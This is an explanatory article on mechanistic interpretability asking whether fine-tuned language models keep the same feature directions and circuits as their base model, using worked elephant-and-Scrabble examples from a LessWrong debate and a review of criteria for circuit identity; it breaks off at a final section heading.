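# Does a fine-tuned model still represent old concepts in the same way? Circuit identity across model versions

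## What are features and circuits, and what does fine-tuning do to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training one from scratch is expensive, so developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They may do this to make it better at conversation or arithmetic, or to teach it facts missing from its original training data. The original model is called the base model, and any model fine-tuned from it is a descendant. A descendant may answer old questions exactly as the base model did, but different internal parts may produce those answers. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies these parts and tries to explain how they produce the network's behaviour.

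Most of what interpretability researchers build applies to one version of one model. A researcher may explain how that version recalls a fact, or train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property from the model's internal state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. Developers want such tools to keep working on the next version, because rebuilding them takes time and computing power. If fine-tuning has moved the model's representation of the concept a monitor is meant to detect, the monitor will still return numbers, but they will no longer measure that concept, and developers won't be able to tell from the numbers alone.

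### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation.

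Heads and MLP blocks do not replace the vector they receive. Each one reads it through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any point in the model:

residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to analyze, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token. The stream is a plain sum, so the input to any attention head splits exactly into the contributions of earlier parts of the model, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some part subtracts it.

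The 768 numbers need not have individual meanings. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than in single coordinates.

### Features, directions and readouts

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this is an elephant". Most research assumes that a model writes each feature along a direction of its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, express an activation h as a weighted sum:

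h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input and wᵢ is its feature direction. A later part of the model that uses the feature has to recover fᵢ from h. It does this by projection, which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in a vector stored in its own weights and adding up the products. That vector is called the readout, and it can differ from the feature direction.

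Suppose a stream has only two numbers, "elephant" has the direction w₁ = (1, 0), and "zoo" has the direction w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A text about an elephant in a zoo activates them with strengths 2 and 1, so h = (2.6, 0.8). Projecting h onto w₁ gives 2.6 instead of the true strength of 2, because the zoo direction overlaps with the elephant direction and adds 0.6. The readout r = (1, −0.75) gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, because its dot product with w₂ is zero. A probe trained to detect elephants tends to end up near r because r removes the zoo's contribution. The probe can therefore detect elephants very well and still be a poor estimate of w₁, the direction along which the model writes them.

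Suppose that fine-tuning moves the elephant direction to (1.3, 0.4). The readout r still returns 1 per unit of strength, so a part of the model that uses r still gets the full signal. If the direction had moved to (0.8, 0.6) instead, r would return 0.35, about a third of the old signal, even though the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is still 0.8. We therefore need to measure how far a feature has moved separately from how much the move disturbs the rest of the model.

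In two dimensions, a readout can cancel only one other direction. Real models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so some directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues explain that this can work because features are sparse, meaning few are active on any one input, and a nonlinear step can suppress the small amount of interference that remains.

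The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which does not fit on a single direction. Many examples support the weak version, but they cannot establish whether the next feature will also be a direction. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In one study the survey describes, of a model trained on Othello moves, linear probes were 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black ones but 99% accurate at telling "my stone" from "your stone". The survey concludes that a claim of linear representation must specify the model, location, feature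 definition and dataset. A fair comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version would keep the location, feature definition and dataset fixed.

Researchers often don't know in advance which features a model has, so they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and sums the results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and nonzero strengths. Each entry in the learned dictionary is called a latent rather than a feature, because it may not match any feature that the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with ones rebuilt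 from a dictionary of 16 million latents, its language modelling dropped to the level of a model with 10% of its pretraining compute. The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general pretraining data lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data had them. The same concerns apply to crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from two models at once.

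### Circuits and how researchers find them

Since every part adds to the same stream, we can draw a model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one node to a later one if the output of the first can reach the second. A circuit is a subgraph that produces a given behaviour. The size of the search for a circuit depends on what counts as a node. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks in the models they study, but 229,376 to 350,208 nodes when they use single MLP neurons instead.

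The main way to find a circuit is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the output of one node with the saved Louvre value.
3. Compare the scores (logits) that the model now gives to "Rome" and "Paris".
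4. Repeat for every node.

If overwriting a node pushes the answer towards Paris, that node carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The experiment can't identify the parts of the model that handle English or predict that a place name should follow, because the two prompts are the same in those respects. To test a single edge, researchers change only what one node passes to one other node.

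The run that supplies the patch determines what it tests. Inserting a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the node is enough to restore the behaviour. The reverse patch tests whether the behaviour needs the node. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in GPT-2 that start contributing only when a researcher disables the head that normally does the work. The compensation is partial, about 0.7 of the lost effect in one study. Backup heads complicate comparisons between model versions, because fine-tuning could shift work onto a head that could already do it.

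Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. The most studied case is a circuit in GPT-2 for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the model should continue with "Mary". The measure is the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name:

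faithfulness = gap with only the circuit active ÷ gap in the full model

The team that found this circuit reported a score of 87%. But "disable" can mean setting an activation to zero, replacing it with an average over many prompts, or taking its value from a different prompt. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as cutting edges instead of nodes, and got scores above 100% and below 0%. They argue that the method partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that work this out, while averages over similar sentences keep that information.

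The formula for faithfulness also varies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the score of a fully disabled model from both the numerator and denominator, so that an empty circuit scores zero. With a gap of 4 in the full model, 3.5 in the circuit and 0.5 with everything disabled, faithfulness is 87.5% under the plain formula and about 86% under this one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence, which measures how much the circuit's predicted probabilities differ from the full model's, so a lower number is better. The scores of a base model and its descendant are therefore comparable only if the same procedure produced both.

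### Kinds of fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) both change a model without adding attention heads or neurons. Full fine-tuning repeats the original training procedure on new data. The model makes predictions, and the training program computes the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen. For a chosen weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. At this rank, the adapter can change the matrix's output along at most eight directions, although later layers may spread the effect much more widely.

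Developers can choose the training data independently of the training method. They may train on conversations, worked arithmetic, or ordinary documents. They usually call training on documents continued pretraining. The model still predicts the next token, as in its first training, but the documents now state new facts, often many times in different wordings. For example, developers might use invented encyclopedia entries and news stories about a newly discovered trait of some animal. The documents need not contain any questions about the trait.

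### What a descendant inherits

Two models trained independently from different random starting points cannot be compared part by part. Swapping two neurons in an MLP block, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the block computes. The same is true of swapping two attention heads in one layer. A random start does not favour any particular order, so "layer 9, head 6" in one model has no natural counterpart in the other. Similarly, a direction that represents elephants in one model's residual stream would have no particular meaning if copied into the other's.

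A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, with every head, neuron and coordinate in the same place, and training then changes the weights. "The same head" therefore means the head at the same position, which developed from the base model's head. A researcher can take a list of heads or a readout vector from the base model and try it directly in the fine-tuned model, without first working out which components correspond.

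A component in a fine-tuned model may not do the same job as the component in the same position in the base model, because the training objective rewards correct predictions regardless of which components produce them. Fine-tuning may weaken one attention head and strengthen its neighbour, or change what a head reads without changing what it writes. It could also rotate a feature direction and all the readouts that depend on it by the same angle. The model would then behave as before, but a probe trained on the base model would fail.

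Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tried the direct transfer on Llama-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their task describes seven boxes and their contents ("The apple is in box F") and then asks for the contents of one. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model and tested heads at the same 72 positions, without adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The circuit kept 97% of the full model's accuracy in Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned on user conversations, and 89% in Goat-7B, which was fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA. It kept 88% in FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA. Random sets of 72 heads scored almost nothing. On this one task, the fine-tuned models clearly still used the heads at these positions, and LoRA made little difference. The scores alone cannot establish that each head still did what it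 had done in Llama-7B. That requires a separate test of what each group of heads passes on.

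## What happens to "elephant" when a model learns a new fact about animals?

Two circuits in a fine-tuned model could both respond to every elephant and still read different directions. An example comes from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many interpretability researchers post. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a page of brief posts by the interpretability researcher, argues that the features a single model uses need not add up to its activations. A commenter then extended Bushnaq's example to fine-tuning.

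### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Bushnaq imagines a language model with 1,000 features for animals, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot". Each has its own direction, and few are active on any one text. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space, spanned by 50 directions for attributes such as furriness, size and length of tail. The elephant direction is therefore a particular mixture of attribute values. A model that represents an animal as nothing more than the sum of its attributes uses an attribute code.

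The 1,000 directions are in superposition, so they must overlap, but only slightly. The cosine between two random unit vectors in 50 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Bushnaq expects the elephant direction to overlap with any one attribute by about that much, so "elephant" should be no closer to "pink" than to "parrot".

Different circuits may read the same activation in different bases (sets of directions). A circuit that stores a fact about elephants reads along the elephant direction, while one that links furry animals to allergies reads along the furriness direction, whichever animal is present. Circuits that deal with houses or economies may even use the size direction. Bushnaq sees no reason why all these circuits should share one basis, even within a single layer.

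This is a problem for the equation that expresses an activation as a weighted sum of features. Suppose that elephants have only three attributes, and let g (grey), b (big) and m (mammal) be perpendicular unit directions. An elephant's activation is g + b + m, which is one unit of each attribute. It is also √3 units of the elephant direction, (g + b + m)/√3. If we count both the attributes and the elephant as features and add them up, we get 2g + 2b + 2m, twice the real activation. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but the dictionary then gives "big" a strength of 0.5, while a circuit that reads b receives 1.

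Logan Riggs, another commenter, suggested choosing whichever mixture of animals and attributes gives the shortest description. An unusually big elephant would be √3 units of "elephant" plus 0.2 units of "big". This description is short and exact, but its strengths still differ from the values that the model's circuits use. The dictionary lists "big" at 0.2, while the circuit that reads b receives 1.2.

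*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation contains features as a weighted sum, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover each feature. In Bushnaq's model, all 1,050 features are accessible, but the activation is not the sum of all 1,050.

The choice of basis also affects how complicated a circuit looks. If the nodes of a graph are animals, a circuit that reads size has 1,000 small edges, one from each animal. If the nodes are attributes, a circuit that connects cats in space with rainbows needs 50 edges just to recognise the cat. Bushnaq compares this to studying a network neuron by neuron, which he considers close to hopeless. That may be too pessimistic, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* lists single neurons with recognisable triggers, such as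 the word "hot" and its variants. Bushnaq proposes splitting the model's weights into simple circuits first, then inferring the features from the directions each circuit reads and writes.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a single underlying dictionary. They assume that activations are sums of features, that at most K features are active on any input, and that the inputs include a rich enough range of combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can represent every input with fewer than K features, and that any exact dictionary with fewer total entries must use at least 2K features on some inputs. For texts about one animal each, the animal dictionary in Bushnaq's example needs one entry per text, while the attribute dictionary needs up to 50. The theorem therefore favours the animal dictionary, which uses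 fewer features per text. But a circuit can read size whether or not that dictionary includes it, so the theorem does not show that circuits read only animals.

Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. On a hierarchy of species, the two largest sizes did best at recovering both the broad groups and the narrow ones. One dictionary can apparently represent both a group and its members, which would make sense if each animal had its own direction in addition to the attributes it shares with others. But these tests compare dictionaries with each other and with known categories, so they don't show which directions a circuit reads.

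### An elephant without its usual attributes

The commenter chanind objected that Bushnaq's model has no real elephant direction. If an animal is only the sum of its attributes, a tiny, furry, pink elephant with no trunk has the same activation as a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. To tell them apart, the model would need a direction that indicates "elephant" whatever the animal looks like. This is a label component, the part of a thing's representation that remains after we remove the directions of all its known attributes.

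Bushnaq agrees that his model cannot represent an elephant without attaching attributes to it, but says it can represent atypical elephants by adding further attributes. With p for pink, a pink elephant is g + b + m + p, and the elephant readout still returns √3, about 1.73. The grey component remains, so the activation contains both colours. Bushnaq accepts such side effects. In his model, a "cute rabbit" comes out slightly cuter than "cute" or "rabbit" alone, which he finds no stranger than associations in his own mind.

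The model could instead replace one attribute with another. J Bostock, also in the thread, gave the example of an elephant with seven attributes. Swapping "big" for "tiny" leaves six of them, so the elephant readout falls to 6/7, or 0.86, of its usual value. Each further swap lowers it again, and the tiny, pink, trunkless elephant would soon be hard to recognise. The number of attributes that can be active at once is also limited, because each one interferes slightly with the others. Bushnaq puts the maximum on the order of √50, or about seven, and notes that random feature directions have a similar limit. His replies cover moderately unusual elephants, but a model with labels could still distinguish the pair with identical attributes, which an attribute code could not.

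Chanind also noted that a model could have a label for elephants and still not read it separately from other features. If every elephant in the training data is grey, a circuit that reads both the label and "grey" performs as well as one that reads the label alone, so training doesn't push the circuit to stop using "grey".

### Teaching the model Scrabble scores

Adam Newgas sided with chanind and asked readers to imagine fine-tuning the model on a new fact about animals, such as whether their names are worth a lot of points in the word game Scrabble. His argument runs as follows:

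1. In the base model, "elephant" is only "grey and big and mammal" and so on. A circuit that stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice has to check for that combination.
2. Fine-tuning adds a feature for "high-scoring". The other directions may rotate a little, but the existing circuits keep working.
3. The new data contain no facts about animals' fears, so training gives the mice circuit no reason to check for "high-scoring" as well.
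4. Some circuits that form during fine-tuning check for the old attributes plus "high-scoring".
5. The old and new circuits therefore check for different combinations. An interpretability tool that labelled the old combination "elephant" has no good way to describe the new one.

Newgas concludes that the base model had "no fundamental notion of an elephant". He contrasts it with a model that would keep some notion of an elephant even if it lost every fact about elephants. In that model, the old and new circuits would both refer to this notion, along with other things.

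The mice circuit plausibly stays as it was. Its readout puts no weight on the new direction, so its output is the same whether or not "high-scoring" is present. The claim about the new circuits needs more support. The circuit that learns the Scrabble score has to recognise the elephant before the model has computed "high-scoring", so it would read the old attributes, as the mice circuit does, and write the new one. Only a circuit in a later layer could then read "high-scoring", unless fine-tuning put the attribute directly into the token's embedding.

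A later circuit that learns another fact about elephants would probably include the new attribute, "high-scoring". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, builds a readout from the activations the circuit receives, and every elephant activation now contains "high-scoring". The readout would exclude the attribute only if the data included enough high-scoring animals for which the other fact was false. Newgas's outcome is therefore likely when the fine-tuning data never separate elephants from their new attribute, much as chanind's circuit keeps "grey" when its training data contain no pink elephants.

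Bushnaq welcomed the example and said he had not thought of it before. He agreed that a tool would be bad if it treated the two circuits as reading the same feature. A good tool would report two circuits whose one-dimensional features are related but distinct.

But Bushnaq denied that the problem is special to attribute codes. Suppose a model has an ordinary elephant direction, and fine-tuning adds features that tend to occur with elephants and lie too close to that direction. Moving the elephant direction slightly would reduce the interference. New circuits would learn to read the moved direction while an old circuit still read the original one. The old circuit might adjust too, because that would lower the model's error, but Bushnaq argued that the same pressure would act on the mice circuit in the attribute code.

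Bushnaq later considered another reading of the objection, in which the old and new readouts in the attribute code differ by something meaningful, "high-scoring", while an ordinary direction may move in a meaningless way. He did not see why this should matter, as long as the tool is precise enough to measure how large the difference is.

### The example in numbers

Let s be the direction for "high-scoring", perpendicular to g, b and m. The two readouts, scaled to length 1, are:

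old readout = (g + b + m)/√3

new readout = (g + b + m + s)/2

The cosine between the old and new "elephant" vectors is 3/(2√3), or 0.87. If elephants had 50 old attributes instead of three, the cosine would be √(50/51), or 0.99. The more a model already represents about elephants, the less one new attribute lowers the cosine.

After fine-tuning, an elephant's activation is g + b + m + s. Deleting one attribute at a time reveals what each circuit depends on:

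| Activation | Old readout returns | New readout returns |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant: g + b + m + s | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| "High-scoring" deleted: g + b + m | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| "Grey" deleted: b + m + s | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| "High-scoring" alone: s | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Deleting s leaves the old reading unchanged and lowers the new one by a quarter. With 50 old attributes, the new reading would fall by only 1/51, or about 2%, so an experimenter would need precise measurements to notice the drop.

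An ordinary direction that moves can produce the same measurements. Suppose e is the elephant direction in the base model, and fine-tuning moves it to 0.87e + 0.5u, where u is a perpendicular direction with no other use. The cosine between old and new is again 0.87. If the activation is two units of the moved direction, deleting u leaves the old reading at 1.73 and lowers the new one from 2 to 1.5. These numbers match the earlier ones because the new readout in the attribute code equals 0.87 times the old readout plus 0.5s, so an experiment that used only elephants could not distinguish the two cases.

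Other inputs can distinguish the directions s and u. The direction s is active for any high-scoring animal, and changing it should change the model's answers about Scrabble. It also partly activates the new elephant circuit when no elephant is present (last row of the table). The direction u has no such pattern. Bushnaq is right that a precise tool could detect both differences, but measuring only their size would not show which other inputs would affect the new circuit.

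Now add a label component, ℓ, perpendicular to all the attributes. If both circuits read it, the readouts are:

old readout = (g + b + m + ℓ)/2

new readout = (g + b + m + s + ℓ)/√5

The cosine between the old and new readouts is 4/(2√5), or 0.89, only slightly higher than the 0.87 without a label. The label becomes visible if we project out the attributes, which means subtracting the part of each readout that lies along g, b, m or s. This leaves ℓ/2 in the old readout and ℓ/√5 in the new one, which point in the same direction. The same projection leaves nothing in the attribute code.

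In a real model, some noise would remain in either case, so a researcher would have to check the remainders' lengths as well as whether they align. The result also depends on a complete list of attributes. If both circuits read "has a trunk" and the researcher forgot to remove it, the trunk direction would remain in both readouts and look like a label. The researcher could check whether the supposed label stays active for an elephant that a text describes as having no trunk.

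A probe trained on activations to estimate the elephant direction tends to find a readout rather than the feature direction itself. *StefanHex's Shortform* describes an alternative, which is to subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it. This can recover the feature direction if the features are uncorrelated. Elephants and greyness are strongly correlated, so the difference would mix the label with the attributes, which a researcher would still have to remove separately.

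Bushnaq argues that his original point does not depend on the label being missing. In his variant, the 1,000 animals lie in 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 in which each animal has a random direction. If the two parts of the elephant direction are equally long, removing the attributes leaves a remainder of length 0.71, so this model has the label that Newgas wanted. Bushnaq argues that any dictionary would still make some of the model's circuits look complicated.

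Whether he is right depends on what the animal circuits read. A dictionary of 50 attributes and 1,000 labels could rebuild every activation. A circuit that read only the elephant label would need one edge, while one that read the whole elephant direction would also need edges from many attributes. There is some reason to expect training to favour the whole direction, because typical interference between animals is lower across all 100 dimensions (about 1/√100, or 0.10) than for the labels alone (0.14).

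### Are shared attributes enough for a shared concept?

One could answer Newgas that the old and new circuits represent the same concept because they share so many attributes. This answer works well for ordinary elephants, since both circuits respond strongly to them. If there are 50 old attributes, they supply 98% of the new circuit's reading.

But a large overlap does not show that two readouts are both for elephants. Suppose that elephants and rhinoceroses have 50 attributes each in the base model and share 48 of them. The cosine between their readouts is 48/50, or 0.96. If fine-tuning then teaches the model five new attributes of elephants, and a new circuit reads all 55, the cosine between the old and new elephant readouts is √(50/55), or 0.95. The old elephant readout is therefore closer to the old rhinoceros readout than to the new elephant readout, so any cosine threshold low enough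 to match the two elephant readouts would also match the elephant with the rhinoceros.

A stricter rule would require the new circuit to read every attribute that the old one read. This would exclude the rhinoceros, but it would match an old circuit for "big mammal" with a new circuit for "elephant", since every elephant is a big mammal. It would also fail when fine-tuning changes an attribute. If the model learned that elephants are brown, the new circuit might read "brown" instead of "grey", and the rule would reject the match even though both circuits are about the same animal.

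A label component handles these cases better. After we remove the attributes, the old and new elephant readouts still share ℓ, the rhinoceros readout contains a different label, and the readout for "big mammal" contains none. The label could move during fine-tuning, as Bushnaq's reply implies, and its two versions would then have a cosine below 1. The circuits would still share something that does not depend on the attributes the model assigns to elephants. In the attribute code, old and new circuits respond to the same elephants only while most of the attributes stay the same. When "brown" replaces "grey" in the three-attribute elephant, the old readout falls from 1.73 to 1.15, while the readout of a circuit that read only ℓ would not fall.

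## What could it mean for two circuits to be the same?

Two circuits can match in one way and differ in another. A shared label component would let an old and a new circuit refer to the same animal, but the two could still use different attention heads or reach their answers by different steps. A researcher who reports that a circuit "survived" fine-tuning may mean that it kept its components, wiring, input-output behaviour, response to interventions, or high-level algorithm.

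| If two circuits have the same … | they may still differ in … | but they cannot differ in … |
|---|---|---|
| components | how the heads and MLP blocks connect, and what each one does | which heads and blocks take part |
| wiring | the strength and sign of each connection | which component reads from which |
| input-output behaviour | everything between input and output | the answer to any tested input |
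| response to interventions | the algorithm that a researcher uses to describe them | the effect of any tested patch |
| high-level algorithm | the components, wiring and feature directions | the sequence of steps |

### Circuits that match in one way and not another

Suppose three heads complete a sentence about John and Mary. In the base model, head A detects that "John" appears twice, head B reads A's output, and head C reads B's output and writes "Mary". In the fine-tuned model, C reads A and B separately. Both models use the same heads, and disabling any one of them damages the answer in both, but the edges between the heads differ. Cutting the edge from A to C would reveal the difference, because it does nothing in the base model. When Prakash and colleagues carried their 72 heads over from Llama-7B, they tested the heads as a set, so the scores don't show whether the same edges still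 connected them.

Circuits with the same wiring can behave differently. In the simplest case, a head's output changes sign, so the head lowers a name's score where it used to raise it. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, imagine a group of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. In a larger brain, the same neurons with the same connections among them may no longer cause flight, because their effect also depends on the other neurons they connect to. Fine-tuning adds no neurons, but a later MLP block could learn to cancel a circuit's output, leaving the circuit intact but with no effect on the answer.

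*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to check on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single image shows its behaviour on all inputs. One network, which draws a skull, came from an open-ended evolutionary search with no fixed target. A second learned to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two outputs matched, but images of what each hidden neuron computes looked completely different. Sweeping weights through a range of values was also much better at varying the underlying concepts in an image in the evolved networks than in those trained by gradient descent. The two skull networks had very different histories, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so we should expect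 a smaller difference after fine-tuning.

Even a network with one hidden number can show the same effect. Suppose one network computes h = x and returns 2h, while another computes h = 2x and returns h. Both return 6 when x is 3, but if we set h to 1, the first returns 2 and the second returns 1. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves a general version for linear networks with two layers of weights, showing that a network's function and its hidden representations do not determine each other.

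To test whether a circuit follows a proposed algorithm, researchers match each variable in the algorithm to some part of the circuit's activations. They patch that part with its value from another run and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several algorithms can pass this test on the same network.

Suppose a circuit holds three numbers, x, y and z, and adds all three in its last step. One researcher proposes that it adds x and y first, and another proposes that it adds y and z first. The numbers are 1, 2 and 3 on the first run and 10, 20 and 30 on the second. Patching x and y from the second run into the first gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33, as the first proposal predicts when its intermediate sum becomes 30. Patching y and z instead gives 1 + 20 + 30 = 51, as the second proposal predicts when its intermediate sum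 becomes 50. Both proposals pass, although the circuit never computes either intermediate sum. If one researcher studied the base model and the other studied the fine-tuned model, they could report different algorithms for identical circuits.

Two circuits can also share an algorithm without sharing any components, just as a wooden and a plastic piece can both be pawns (Fodor and Lepore's example). Fine-tuning could move every step of a circuit to a neighbouring head and preserve the algorithm. This criterion becomes stricter as the description of the algorithm becomes more detailed. "Find the name that appears only once and copy it" fits many circuits that would count as different if the description included how they find the name. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats two interpretations as equivalent when the sets of circuits that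 could implement them are equivalent.

The right criterion for sameness depends on what a researcher wants to reuse. A probe trained on the base model works on the fine-tuned model only if the feature stays in the same layer and along a similar direction, so a match in behaviour or algorithm is not enough. A developer who suppresses an unwanted behaviour by disabling certain attention heads needs the fine-tuned model to respond to this as the base model did, regardless of which algorithm best describes it.

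### Comparing heads across separately trained models

The cognitive scientist Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what a finding about one model's circuit lets us expect in another model. He takes his approach from neuroscience. No two brains are alike, but researchers still classify cells by the genes they express, the cells they connect to and the patterns of their activity over time. For language models, he proposes five axes along which components could correspond:

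- **Functional:** they do the same job, wherever they are in the model.
- **Developmental:** they emerge at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
- **Configurational:** they occupy similar regions of weight space or activation space.

Induction heads correspond along four of these axes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths and after similar amounts of training. They work with heads that attend to the previous token. In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott notes that he knows of no study of their configuration.

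Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training, in sizes of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size came in nine versions trained from different random seeds, for a total of 36 models. He ran 16 checkpoints of each model on ten English stories of about 1,000 words and scored every head as follows:

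1-back score = average share of attention that each token, after the first, gives to the token just before it

If the last three tokens of a four-token sentence give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of their attention to the previous token, the head scores 0.8.

In all four model sizes, 1-back heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion training tokens. The highest-scoring head's score rose similarly over training across models, with an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and their best heads reached higher scores.

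The heads' layer positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers.

These scores describe attention patterns, and Trott did not disable or patch any heads. A head can attend to the previous token without the model using what it copies, so he calls his 1-back heads putative. He describes a shared function as the minimal standard for saying that components of two models do the same thing. Evidence on the other axes can strengthen such a claim but cannot replace evidence about function.

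### What the axes reveal about a descendant

Trott designed his axes for separately trained models, and they need a different interpretation when the comparison is between a base model and its descendant. This is clearest for position. If differently numbered heads do the same job in two Pythia seeds, the difference means nothing, but in a descendant it means that fine-tuning has moved the job to another head. A matching number is weaker evidence that the job has stayed in place, because a head keeps its number even if its job changes.

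Comparing when circuits emerged, the original use of the developmental axis, doesn't help here. The two models share all their training up to the start of fine-tuning, so any circuit they both inherited emerged at the same time. Researchers can still save checkpoints during fine-tuning and check whether an old circuit weakens while a new one takes over its function.

The relational axis remains informative because fine-tuning can change what a head reads without changing the head's position in the model. The configurational axis becomes easier to use because we can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. But the size of the difference doesn't reliably predict its effect, since a large change may do nothing if no active feature uses those weights, and a small change could alter a circuit's output if it lies along a direction the circuit reads.

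Function must still be tested separately. Attention patterns are a particularly risky substitute after fine-tuning, because training may change the vector a head writes while leaving its attention pattern exactly as it was in the base model.

### A circuit and the concept it reads

Even if two circuits match in all these ways, they may not read the same concept. Suppose a model has an elephant direction, and one circuit reads it to predict that elephants fear mice. The developers then fine-tune the model on documents that also call mammoths "elephants". The early layers learn to write the elephant direction whenever a text mentions a mammoth. The mice circuit has the same heads, edges and weights as before, and patching in an old elephant activation gives the same result. But the circuit now also predicts that mammoths fear mice, because the direction it reads represents a broader category.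 A researcher would find this change only by testing texts about mammoths.

The concept can also stay the same while the set of circuits that read it grows. If fine-tuning teaches the model Scrabble scores, a new circuit may read the existing elephant direction without changing what activates that direction. Comparing all the circuits that involve elephants would then show a difference, even though the model still represents elephants the same way.

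A concept may have more than one circuit, even in the base model. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training often splits a concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. For example, a model might use one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another in physics, so learning a better method in calculus would not improve its arithmetic in physics. Their experiments support this only for small image networks. If it also holds for language models, fine-tuning could change one mechanism and leave the other intact, and the question of whether the arithmetic circuit survived would have no single answer.

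Fodor and Lepore likewise argue that a method for matching brain states across two brains does not thereby match what those states represent. They add that if each content had its own type of brain state, then "that's red" and "I have decided to paint the cat red" would have a brain state in common, and they knew of no evidence for this. In a model, the counterpart of that common state would be a feature direction that is active in every text about something red. Whether a model has such a direction needs to be tested, because finding the same circuit in two versions does not establish whether it does.

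### Does a new belief change a concept?

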